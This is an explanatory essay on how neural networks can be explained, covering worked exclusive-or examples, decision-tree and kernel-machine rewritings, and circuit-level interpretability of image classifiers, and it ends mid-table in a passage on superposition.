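# Explaining neural networks: as layers of neurons, as black boxes, or by simpler models

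## What a neural network is and what explaining one means

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. It consists of many small computing units joined by adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Large language models are neural networks, and so are most systems that recognise speech or label photographs. The name goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 described a simplified nerve cell as a device for computing logical propositions. Jurafsky and Martin (2024) point out in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that modern networks no longer draw on that biology.

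Explaining a neural network means making clear why it produces the outputs it does. A mechanistic explanation describes how the network's internal parts interact to produce its behaviour. A black-box explanation uses only the inputs, outputs, training data or task. A third kind of explanation replaces the network with a simpler model, one that is smaller or better understood and whose behaviour matches the network's closely enough to predict it. Researchers disagree about which of these approaches works and about what should count as an explanation.

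### Neurons, layers and weights

A neuron, or unit, takes a list of numbers x1, …, xn and returns one number. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias b), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

a = f(z)

The result a is the neuron's activation. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. An older choice is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total z is 0.87. A sigmoid turns this into an activation of 0.70, while a ReLU would leave it at 0.87.

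A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs. Its activations form a list, or vector, which the next layer takes as input. The last layer produces the network's output, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The number of layers is the network's depth, hence the "deep" in deep learning.

Without the nonlinear function, stacked layers could compute only what a single layer can. If every neuron only took a weighted sum and added a bias, two layers would compute W2(W1x + b1) + b2, where W1 and W2 are the tables of weights and b1 and b2 are the lists of biases. This multiplies out to W′x + b′, which is a single layer with different weights and biases.

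### A network small enough to work by hand

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single perceptron, an early kind of neuron, cannot compute it. A perceptron outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. To compute exclusive-or, it would need b ≤ 0 for the input (0, 0), w1 + b > 0 for (1, 0), w2 + b > 0 for (0, 1), and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0 for (1, 1). Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Since b ≤ 0, w1 + w2 + b must also be above zero, which contradicts the last condition.

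Two layers are enough. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a solution with two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden neuron adds up the inputs. The second stays at 0 until the total exceeds 1, and the output layer subtracts twice the excess from the total. (The textbook also applies a ReLU to the output, which changes nothing on these four inputs.) The hidden layer maps the inputs in the two middle rows, (0, 1) and (1, 0), from opposite corners of a square to the same activations, (1, 0). A straight line can then separate the cases where the answer is 1 from those where it is 0.

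### Training, and the transformer

Here the textbook simply stipulates the weights. In practice a computer finds them, starting from small random numbers. It needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For a network that assigns probabilities to possible answers, the usual loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability on the correct answer: about 0.11 if p is 0.9, and about 2.3 if p is 0.1. Gradient descent then repeats one step many times,

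θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights and biases (together, the parameters), L for the loss, and η for a small step size. The gradient ∇L records how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, so subtracting a little of it moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the first layer.

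Large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a vector, 512 numbers long in the original 2017 transformer. The vector passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each component in a block takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, and this running total is called the residual stream. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another. For a given token, it computes a score for that token and each earlier one, converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and uses these as weights in a sum of vectors derived from those positions. Several attention heads, each with its own parameters, do this in parallel. A feedforward layer then processes each position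 separately. This layer is an ordinary network with one hidden layer, 2,048 neurons wide in the original. After the last block, a final step turns the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token.

### Two senses of "black box"

The exclusive-or network has nine parameters, counting an output bias of zero. Modern networks can have trillions, according to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). Anyone who has a network's parameter file can read all of them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress how unusual this is for a science: an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient, and knows the exact equation by which training changes the weights. The paper concludes that the obstacle to a theory is "complexity" and not "opacity".

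Reading a trillion numbers at one a second would take about 32,000 years, and the reader would still have only a list. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, says that a model looks opaque when too many elements matter for a person to follow the steps in a reasonable time. Access to the numbers also helps little because there is no designer who can explain them. A programmer decides how a conventional program should solve its problem, but *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) observes that developers have limited influence over how a machine learning system does so. That is much of the method's appeal, because training can find subtle solutions that nobody would have thought to write.

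The term "black box" has two senses, and people switch between them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) separates a function that is proprietary from one that is too complicated for any human to comprehend. Disclosure would solve the first problem but not the second, because nobody understands the function even when they can see inside it. A commercial chatbot that customers can reach only over the internet is a black box to them in both senses, but to the company's own engineers only in the second. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, use the term in the second sense and apply it to all but the very simplest neural networks. Researchers can give a black-box explanation even of a network whose weights they have, since they may still find it more useful to study the outputs.

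### Three questions that often pass for one

The complaint that nobody understands neural networks can mean several things. One is that nobody knows why training finds functions that generalise, meaning that they perform well on inputs absent from the training data. Suppose someone trains a network on every row of the exclusive-or table except (1, 1). Ordinary "or", which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, fits the three remaining rows as well as exclusive-or does. Since the data don't determine which function the network learns, something in the learning method must. A tendency to favour some functions over others that fit equally well is called an inductive bias. In an example from Griffiths and colleagues, a learner who sees that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid might think of the number line and guess that "3,4 -> 5" is valid too, or might notice only which characters appeared and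 guess "3,4 -> 3".

The puzzle is harder for large networks. Classical learning theory worked best for simple models with few parameters, and Simon and colleagues note that neural networks generalise better than it can guarantee or explain. They propose to explain this with a mathematical theory of the training process, which they call learning mechanics. It mainly describes coarse averages and has little to do with what individual neurons represent.

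What a particular model has learned is a different matter, because it concerns one finished set of weights. A theory of training might show that networks of a certain kind, shown three rows of the table, usually settle on "or". This network might still have learned something else, and even if it did learn "or", the theory might not explain how it computes it. Davies and Khakzar divide the inquiry into two questions: which properties of the input the network represents internally, and what operations it carries out on those representations. The search for circuits, the working parts of a trained network, is part of this inquiry.

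The third question is what the model will do on new inputs, and it is usually the one that users and regulators care about. It is sometimes easy to answer without knowing anything about the other two. Someone told that a network computes exclusive-or correctly can fill in all four rows of the table without seeing the weights. But exclusive-or is defined only for zeros and ones, so the definition doesn't tell us what the network will output for (0.5, 0.5). The network described above outputs 1, which a person can find out only by trying the input or looking inside the network.

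### Marr's levels

Some disagreements about explanation go away once it is clear what each explanation is about. The usual way to make this clear is to use the three levels of analysis that David Marr, a vision researcher, set out in a 1982 book. Griffiths and colleagues retell his example of bird flight, in which two true explanations answer different questions. One uses aerodynamics to explain how a wing of a certain shape generates lift. The other describes feathers, muscles and bones.

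Marr's computational level concerns the problem a system solves. The exclusive-or network's problem is to output 1 when the inputs differ. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and the representations it uses. This network adds the inputs, then subtracts twice the amount by which the total exceeds 1. The implementation level concerns how a physical system or a piece of software carries out the procedure. Here, that means particular weights in particular neurons, and ultimately a chip multiplying numbers.

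The levels are partly independent. Double both weights going into h1 and halve the weight coming out of it, and the procedure is the same although the numbers are different. More important for what follows, the problem does not fix the procedure. Consider a second network:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

This one compares its inputs instead of adding them, and outputs the size of the difference, which on the four rows of the table is again exclusive-or. Many algorithms can perform a given task, so success at the task does not reveal which one a model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) names this as a common motivation for looking inside networks. Griffiths and colleagues warn against inferring that a system applies rules of logic internally because its behaviour agrees with them. Logic may only be a correct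 description of the problem, and the mechanism may be quite different.

The levels are harder to apply to a large trained network. Davies and Khakzar point out that until someone has interpreted the network, a researcher can describe the algorithmic level only by calling the activation vectors the representations and the whole calculation from input to output the algorithm, which is correct but trivial. One sentence was enough to describe the algorithmic level for exclusive-or because the network was tiny and its weights were round numbers. It is an open question whether such a sentence exists for any given behaviour of a language model.

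### Three tests of an explanation

Williams and colleagues propose judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Two tests for any kind of explanation follow from this. A good explanation should predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find the explanation, and it should let a person work out in advance what an intervention will do. The two exclusive-or networks show why passing these tests takes more than fitting the known behaviour. The table gives the output of each network, first intact and then with the neuron h2 held at 0.

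| Input | Adding network | Comparing network | Adding, h2 held at 0 | Comparing, h2 held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The description "It computes exclusive-or" is true of both networks and explains the first four rows of both intact columns. It doesn't explain the fifth row, where the networks disagree, or the damage caused by disabling a neuron. The one-sentence algorithms correctly predict all of these results.

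One can intervene on a network's training data, size or input as well as on its neurons, so the test of intervention does not by definition favour explanations from the parts. An account of inductive bias passes the test if it correctly predicts what happens when someone removes a row from the training set, even if it never mentions neurons.

The remaining test is that an explanation should be shorter than what it explains. A complete list of the weights predicts every output and the effect of every intervention, since anyone can use it to run the calculation, but nobody would accept it as an explanation. Simon and colleagues compare such a list to a map at the full resolution of the world, which would be as large as the world and of little use. Shortening saves little when a network has nine parameters, but an explanation of a trillion parameters has to leave out nearly everything if a person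 is to hold it in mind, and it will lose some predictions as a result. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* accepts this loss as normal, on the grounds that no good explanation is faithful to every aspect of a system. What can safely be left out depends on the purpose. Williams and colleagues expect that controlling a model's outputs, understanding how it generalises and detecting deception may each require dividing the same network into different parts.

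## Networks as fitted functions, without the neuron vocabulary

Any explanation of a large network leaves out nearly everything, and it can leave out the neurons too. Zack M. Davis (2024), in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, argues that deep learning is a way of fitting curves and that words borrowed from brains and animals obscure this. The long phrase in the title is Davis's substitute for "neural networks". Davis thinks the word "training" makes people imagine a wild animal that may one day turn on its master.

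The post's main example is a program that learned to play Atari games. Q-learning, an older method, keeps a table with a row for every state of a game and a column for every action, and each entry estimates how much that action will add to the score. A table doesn't work for Pong because the same arrangement of ball and paddles almost never comes up twice. In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a network that estimates the same values and gives similar estimates for similar states. Davis considers this account very different from one about a digital brain that learns to play.

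A straight line fitted to points by least squares doesn't represent squared error, and Davis sees no reason to expect or want a larger function fitted the same way to represent its loss. The function reflects the data: "the model is the dataset". Davis grants that nobody has a mechanistic understanding of how these functions perform their tasks, and doesn't rule out that one could contain an agent.

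Several readers replied that the phrase "function approximation" rules out very little. If a function can be anything at all, we can't infer its value on one input from its value on another, so predicting its value on new inputs requires some account of which functions training prefers. One commenter doubts that anybody has such an account and gives sparse parity and protein folding as examples. Sparse parity extends exclusive-or to a long string of bits. The answer is 1 when an odd number of ones appear in a few fixed positions, and the learner does not know which positions count. If they are 1, 3 and 9, the string 101000001 has ones in all three, so the answer is 1. A tiny circuit can compute this, but according to the commenter, a network needs exponential size to learn it once the data contain a little noise. Networks do learn protein folding, even though people tried for decades to find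 its regularities and failed. It is unclear in what sense the first function is complicated and the second simple.

Davis answered that parity may be harder than it sounds, because every noisy bit inverts the answer, and that folding may be easier, because evolution produced it. This explanation may well be right, but it was made after the fact.

A different commenter asked how the function is computed. Good chess seems to require looking ahead, so a search for an accurate chess function may well find one that itself searches. The two exclusive-or networks illustrate the same point on a small scale, since both fit all four rows of the table but disagree at (0.5, 0.5). Another reader called the whole argument an example of the "just" fallacy, like calling a tiger just a set of atoms. Davis replied that the post was for people who have read a great deal about the future of AI and no textbooks.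 This seems fair as teaching. Curve fitting accurately describes training, but it describes the training of every network equally well, so explaining a particular network requires further facts about its curve.

### What universal approximation guarantees

Davis's remark that such functions can approximate any function rests on a theorem. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error above zero, some network with one hidden layer stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. George Cybenko proved this for networks built from sigmoid functions in 1989, and later proofs cover ReLU and nearly every other nonlinear function in use.

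With one input and ReLU neurons, the proof can almost be done by drawing. The neuron ReLU(x − c) is flat up to c and rises afterwards, so adding a multiple of it to a curve bends the curve at c. We can therefore mark points on the target function and join them with straight lines, using one neuron per line. For x² between 0 and 1, 50 equal pieces need 50 neurons and miss the target by at most 0.0001.

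The theorem puts no useful limit on the number of neurons needed. With ten inputs and the same spacing, this construction cuts the region into 50¹⁰ boxes, or about 98 quadrillion. Poggio (2025), in *Deep Learning*, a lecture in MIT's course on statistical learning theory, therefore asks for a class of functions that can approximate a broad range of targets without an exponential number of parameters. The course's thesis is that this is possible because the functions that matter are compositions of simpler ones, though Poggio calls this a conjecture that may be wrong.

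Composition can certainly save neurons. Written in terms of the sum s = x1 + x2, the adding exclusive-or network is

y = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1).

As s goes from 0 to 2, y rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If we double y and feed it into a second copy of the network as its s, the new output rises and falls twice. Each further copy doubles the count, so ten copies, with 20 neurons in total, produce a zigzag with 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces. A single hidden layer bends its output at most once per neuron, so it would need at least 1,023 neurons to produce the same curve. Matus Telgarsky proved a general result of this kind in 2015. As University of Washington (2026) lecture notes summarise it, there are small deep networks that no small shallow network can approximate.

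The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the good network. Small networks for sparse parity exist, but according to the commenter, gradient descent fails to reach them. Statistical guarantees can have a similar gap. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues discuss Johannes Schmidt-Hieber's proof about least-squares estimation over a class of sparse networks. The proof concerns the best-fitting network in the class, which gradient descent may not find.

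The theorem guarantees nothing outside the chosen region. Beyond it, the 50-piece approximation of x² keeps following its last line, so at x = 10 it outputs 18.82 instead of 100.

### Linear pieces

The graph of a ReLU network is a straight line between bends, or a flat sheet if the network has several inputs. Three rows are therefore enough to describe the adding network completely.

| Range of s | h1 | h2 | Output |
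|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 0 | off | off | 0 |
| 0 < s ≤ 1 | on | off | s |
| s > 1 | on | on | 2 − s |

More generally, Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk showed that a network can be rewritten exactly as a composition of max-affine spline operators, according to *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025). Each operator computes several weighted sums, adds a constant to each, and keeps the largest result. ReLU, which keeps the larger of z and 0, is the simplest case.

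Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs 0, and a list of which ones do which identifies the piece that contains a given input. With that list fixed, the layers multiply out into a single weighted sum, whose weights exactly explain the output near that input. The adding network outputs x1 + x2 at (0.2, 0.3), so raising either input raises the output, but at (1, 0.5) it outputs 2 − x1 − x2, so raising either input lowers it. A network that takes a 784-pixel image as input has 784 such weights per output on each piece, and a person can display them as another image.

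The pieces pass the test of prediction, since they give the right output for every input, including ones that nobody has tried. They also give it where the function is useless as exclusive-or, for instance −2 at (2, 2). Interventions on neurons are harder. Consider a network with three hidden neurons:

y = 2 − ReLU(s) + 2·ReLU(−s) − 2·ReLU(1 − s)

This network has the same three pieces and agrees with the adding network on every input. Holding its second neuron, ReLU(−s), at 0 changes nothing on the four rows of the exclusive-or table, but holding the adding network's second neuron at 0 changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2. A person who knows only the outputs on each piece cannot predict either result, because different neurons can produce the same function.

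The rewriting is also not exact for language models because, as a commenter on Davis's post pointed out, transformers are not piecewise linear. Attention multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input, which produces curves. Curved activation functions such as the sigmoid cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Monke and colleagues note that short straight segments can approximate these functions, but that the number of regions may then grow too large for their method.

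### The same pieces as a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives an answer at the end of each branch, called a leaf. Small trees are among the easiest models to follow, so Aytekin (2022) caused some surprise by claiming, in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, that fully connected and convolutional networks can be converted exactly into decision trees.

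The conversion turns each neuron into a yes-or-no question. For the adding network, the first question is whether s is above 0. If it isn't, the output is 0. If it is, the second question is whether s is above 1. If it is, the output is 2 − s, and otherwise it is s. The same method works for deeper networks. Once the first layer's questions are answered, the total entering each second-layer neuron is a weighted sum of the original inputs, but the sum is different on every branch. The tree therefore needs a separate version of each later question for every combination of earlier answers.

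The tree can grow exponentially because each neuron can double the number of branches, giving up to 2^N leaves for N neurons. A layer of 2,048 neurons, the width of the feedforward layer in the original transformer, has 2^2,048 conceivable on-off patterns, a number with 617 digits. If the layer has 512 inputs, most of these patterns can't occur, but the number that can may still have about 500 digits. In the zigzag network, 20 neurons already produce 1,024 different lines, and an exact tree needs a leaf for each.

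In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee show that a network derived from the slopes of a ReLU network needs only M neurons to represent a tree with 2^M leaves. The leaves share parameters, so a few weights determine all of them. Someone reading the tree leaf by leaf would see a huge number of separate rules and might never notice that so few weights generated them.

A tree predicts the effects of interventions better than a list of pieces does, provided that we still know which neuron each question belongs to. In the adding network, holding h2 at 0 amounts to always answering "no" to the second question. The input (1, 1) then reaches the leaf with output s, and the tree correctly predicts 2. But holding h1 at 0 sends (1, 1) to a leaf where h1 is off and h2 is on. No ordinary input reaches that leaf, so anyone trying to keep the tree small would have pruned it. The pruned tree still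 gives every output of the intact network, but it lacks some of the information needed to predict how the network behaves when damaged.

Recent work has made the conversion take less computation, but the trees are still hard to read. Monke and colleagues extend the theory to recurrent networks and networks with biases, and give an algorithm that saves time and memory. They still warn of scaling problems on images and say the trees may be too complex to understand, because each question combines many inputs. The narrower goal of *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) is a tree equivalent to the network for a set of decisions the network has computed. Such a tree can be smaller, but it is guaranteed to match the network only on that set.

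A tree too large to read can still help show that a short explanation is wrong, which is a more promising use than reading it. Monke and colleagues use the exact linear function at a leaf to calculate how much each input contributed to an output. They compare the results with popular methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate contributions by varying the input and watching the output. In test cases where they knew the right answer, only the calculation from the tree matched it, and the disagreement grew in more complex cases. They concede that "importance" has several reasonable meanings and that such a comparison may favour whichever meaning its designers prefer.

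### Training examples as the parts

A kernel machine predicts by comparison with stored examples:

f(x) = a1·K(x, x1) + … + am·K(x, xm) + b

Here x1 to xm are the training inputs, K is a measure of similarity called the kernel, and the coefficients a1 to am and the constant b are fixed once training ends. A common choice makes K large for nearby points and small for distant ones. The closest examples are then responsible for the response, which *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) gives as the reason such models are interpretable. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) claims that deep networks have this form too. If so, Davis's slogan that the model is the dataset would be close to a theorem.

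The derivation starts from gradient descent with steps so small that the parameters θ move along a smooth curve:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Suppose that L is a sum of losses on the training examples, and let gi be the rate at which the loss on example i changes as the network's output on that example changes. By the chain rule, ∇L is the sum of gi·∇f(xi) over all the examples. The output on any other input x changes only because θ changes, so

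df(x)/dt = ∇f(x)·dθ/dt = −Σi gi·kt(x, xi), where kt(x, xi) = ∇f(x)·∇f(xi).

The quantity kt is the tangent kernel at time t. It measures how far a small training step on xi moves the output on x. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

f(x) = f0(x) − Σi ∫ gi·kt(x, xi) dt,

where f0 is the network before training. Up to this point the only idealisation is the smooth path. To obtain the form of a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel K(x, xi) as the integral of kt(x, xi) over training, and divides and multiplies each term by it:

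ai = −∫ gi·kt(x, xi) dt / ∫ kt(x, xi) dt

Now f(x) = Σi ai·K(x, xi) + b, with b = f0(x), but each ai also depends on the test input x. Each coefficient averages the pull of a training example over time, with more weight on the moments when that example was similar to x. Two test inputs can therefore have the same path kernel value with an example but different coefficients for it. Suppose training has two phases, each lasting one unit of time, and the pull of one example, −gi, falls from 4 in the first phase to 1 in the second as the network learns to fit it.

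| | First phase | Second phase | Path kernel | Contribution | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of the example | 4 | 1 | | | |
| Similarity to input A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 3.25 |
| Similarity to input B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |

An ordinary kernel machine would have to give A and B the same contribution. The problem is worse if similarity can change sign. If similarity is 1 in the first phase and −1 in the second, the path kernel is 0 although the example contributed 3, and multiplying 0 by a coefficient cannot give 3.

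Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients and b depend on x, but argues that they still play a similar role to ordinary example weights. They become constant if the tangent kernel never changes, which happens in theory for extremely wide networks. Domingos also draws the bolder conclusion that deep learning doesn't really discover new representations of data and only selects from features fixed in advance, namely the gradients of a predefined function. But those gradients depend on θ, which changes during training, so in ordinary networks the features change as the network learns. The theorem therefore seems to me compatible with deep learning discovering new representations.

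*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes both the smooth path and the dependence on x. Real gradient descent computes the training gradients once, at the start of a step, and then jumps. Bell and colleagues draw a straight line between the weights before and after the jump, hold the training gradients fixed along it, and average the gradient on the test input over it. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the sum exactly equals the change in output. Repeating this for every step gives one kernel machine per step.

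These combine into a single kernel machine if the pull of each example stays constant throughout training. An example's pull normally weakens as the network fits it, but it stays constant if we count the final conversion to log-probabilities as part of the network. The usual loss, −log p, is then minus one of the outputs, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. The weakening now appears in the gradient of log p, and therefore in the kernel. The network must also start with the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero.

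They tested the result on three clusters of points in 100 dimensions, where the kernel machine reproduced a small network's outputs to within the computer's rounding error. For a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, they needed 200 points along each training step for a close match, and the one-point approximation from earlier work was visibly inaccurate. The algebra therefore holds in practice, but the resulting kernel machine lacks the legibility that made kernel machines attractive. The kernel values were not proportional to distance from the test input, and the model was often most confident far from any training data. Bell and colleagues found that most contributions reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation, which is rather the opposite of Domingos's reading.

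*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), which recounts this work, cites as a strength of kernel methods that they split a prediction into a contribution from each training example. Bell and colleagues point out that a different route between the same two sets of weights, such as changing one weight at a time, gives another kernel machine with the same outputs. The contributions therefore depend partly on which route is chosen. They also don't predict the effect of deleting an example and retraining, because the weights would follow another path and every remaining term in the sum would change.

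### Following training one step at a time

A more modest rewriting has produced more. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, begin with an identity that nobody could dispute:

fT(x) = f0(x) + Σt [ft(x) − ft−1(x)]

A trained network's output is its initial output plus the changes made at each of T training steps. A linear estimate, ∇ft−1(x)·(θt − θt−1), can replace each change and is accurate when steps are small. Older work often used a single linear estimate for all of training, made from the starting weights. On a three-layer network that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, the step-by-step version was more accurate by orders of magnitude, and its error was negligible at low learning rates.

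When the loss is squared error, these estimates express each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels plus a term that depends on the initial network. The effective number of parameters, a measure of complexity, is the sum of the squared weights behind a prediction, multiplied by the number of training examples and averaged over the inputs of interest. For a model with 1,000 training examples, this measure is 1 if the model always predicts the average label, since each weight is then 1/1,000, and 1,000 if it copies a single label each time.

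Jeffares and colleagues applied this measure to double descent, in which test error falls as networks grow, rises as they become just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. They trained networks of increasing width to tell cats from dogs. Past the point of perfect fit, the effective number of parameters kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images, so the larger networks used a simpler function on new inputs. A similar gap opened during grokking, where a network starts to do well on test data long after it has fitted the training data. Both phenomena were already known, so the researchers expected the curves to have this shape. But the measure needs no test labels, so in principle a researcher could use it before knowing how well a network generalises.

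They also changed the initial weights in one grokking experiment, expecting that a better starting point would leave less to learn from the data. The original network starts with unusually large weights, so it makes wild initial predictions that it first has to unlearn. With weights of normal size, it generalised after about 100 steps instead of 100,000 and used far fewer effective parameters.

The clearest prediction concerns gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain. These often beat neural networks on spreadsheet-like data. Jeffares and colleagues noticed that both methods produce the same kind of sum, with similarities to training examples multiplied by errors, and differ only in how they measure similarity. In a tree, the similarities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for any test input, but a network's tangent kernel has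 no such limit. They therefore expected networks' performance to worsen more than trees' on inputs unlike the training data. On a housing dataset and several others, they raised the share of test inputs that lay far from the centre of the data. The networks' errors grew faster than the trees', and the tangent kernel took more extreme values. The trees were already ahead on ordinary inputs, so extreme kernel values account for only part of the difference.

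A third study used the telescoping model to try to explain why weight averaging works, with mixed results. If two copies of a network train together up to some point and then separately, averaging their weights sometimes gives a model as good as either. This may be because the output depends linearly on the weights once the gradients stop changing, which makes averaging the weights the same as averaging the predictions. In an image classifier, averaging began to work at about the time the gradients stabilized. But some gradients kept changing, and in a pretrained network where averaging worked better, one group of them changed more than before. Jeffares and colleagues conclude that gradient stability cannot fully explain the effect.

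Their method requires gradients for every training and test example at every step, which they expect to be too expensive for very large networks.

### When an exact restatement explains something

Every ReLU network can be rewritten as a set of linear pieces or as a decision tree, and every network trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a sum over its training path. This is true even of a network that has memorised random labels, so the existence of such a rewriting cannot explain why one network generalises and another does not. The objection to "just" function approximation applies equally here. Any explanation has to come from some feature of the particular pieces, tree or sum.

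The exact rewritings are also too long to read in full. A tree can have exponentially more leaves than the network has neurons. The exact path kernel requires the training data and the weights at every training step, which comes to ten billion stored weights for a network with a million parameters trained for 10,000 steps. An exact rewriting is still useful for extracting something short that is certain to be right, such as the weights that apply near one input. Jeffares and colleagues gave up exactness for an estimate that they could summarise in a single number.

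The zigzag network shows how much can depend on finding the right summary. Its function has 1,024 pieces when written as a list and at least 1,024 leaves when written as a tree, but "a zigzag with 512 equal teeth" is just as accurate between 0 and 2 and mentions no neurons. That summary is not enough to predict what happens if someone holds the second neuron in the last copy at 0, which leaves 256 teeth, each twice as tall. Predicting this requires knowing that the network folds its input ten times and that this neuron makes the last fold.

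## Features and circuits: explaining a network from its parts

We knew that a neuron in the zigzag network made the last fold because we had built the network ourselves. A trained network has no such labels, and mechanistic interpretability tries to work them out from the weights. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares an unexplained network to a program in which every variable, from is_line to is_car, has lost its definition. To reverse engineer the network, we would have to understand all the neurons and then the weights that connect them. Many neurons proved hard to understand, so much of the work since then has looked for a better unit than the neuron to start from.

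### A car detector in InceptionV1

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. Its examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Each neuron in this network responds to one small window of the picture at a time, using the same weights for every window. The weights between two neurons therefore form a grid, which shows where in the window the earlier neuron has to fire to excite the later one.

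One neuron in a middle layer detects cars. It takes input from three earlier neurons, which detect car windows, car bodies and wheels. The grid of weights from the window detector is positive at the top, so a window there excites the car detector. The grid from the wheel detector is positive at the bottom. The neuron so responds most strongly to a car body with windows above and wheels below, and we can predict from the weights alone that an upside-down car should excite it less.

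Other circuits were less obvious, such as the one that detects dog heads in InceptionV1, which has to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog. Over several layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and both then feed a neuron that responds to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent found such a structured solution, because the network could have simply responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

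Sceptics had argued that such neurons only seem to detect objects and really respond to texture or some other correlated pattern. Olah and colleagues answer with seven kinds of evidence about neurons that detect curves. When they adjusted an image to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, a curve appeared. When they rotated a picture that excited it, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation started to respond. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. They concede that a neuron might have a rare second use, and that they don't understand many of the smaller weights.

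Olah and colleagues rebuilt only the curve detectors by hand. They did not test their account of the dog circuit by editing its weights, leaving that to a later article. The circuits also cover only a tiny part of the classifier, and *Zoom In* does not explain how the whole network labels a photograph. Olah and colleagues hope that, with enough effort, statements about the model's behaviour will break down into statements about circuits.

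### More features than neurons

Another neuron in InceptionV1, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images adjusted to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so it isn't detecting a subtle look they share. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they make the weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

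The car detector shows how such neurons can arise. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than reserving a neuron for cars. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents. Olah and colleagues call the sharing of neurons by several features superposition. They think superposition saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

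Suppose an activation vector has only two entries, which may be negative, and the network uses them to store three features as arrows at equal angles, with A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature back by multiplying each entry of the vector by the matching entry of that feature's arrow, adding the products and applying a ReLU.

| Features present | Stored vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
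|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

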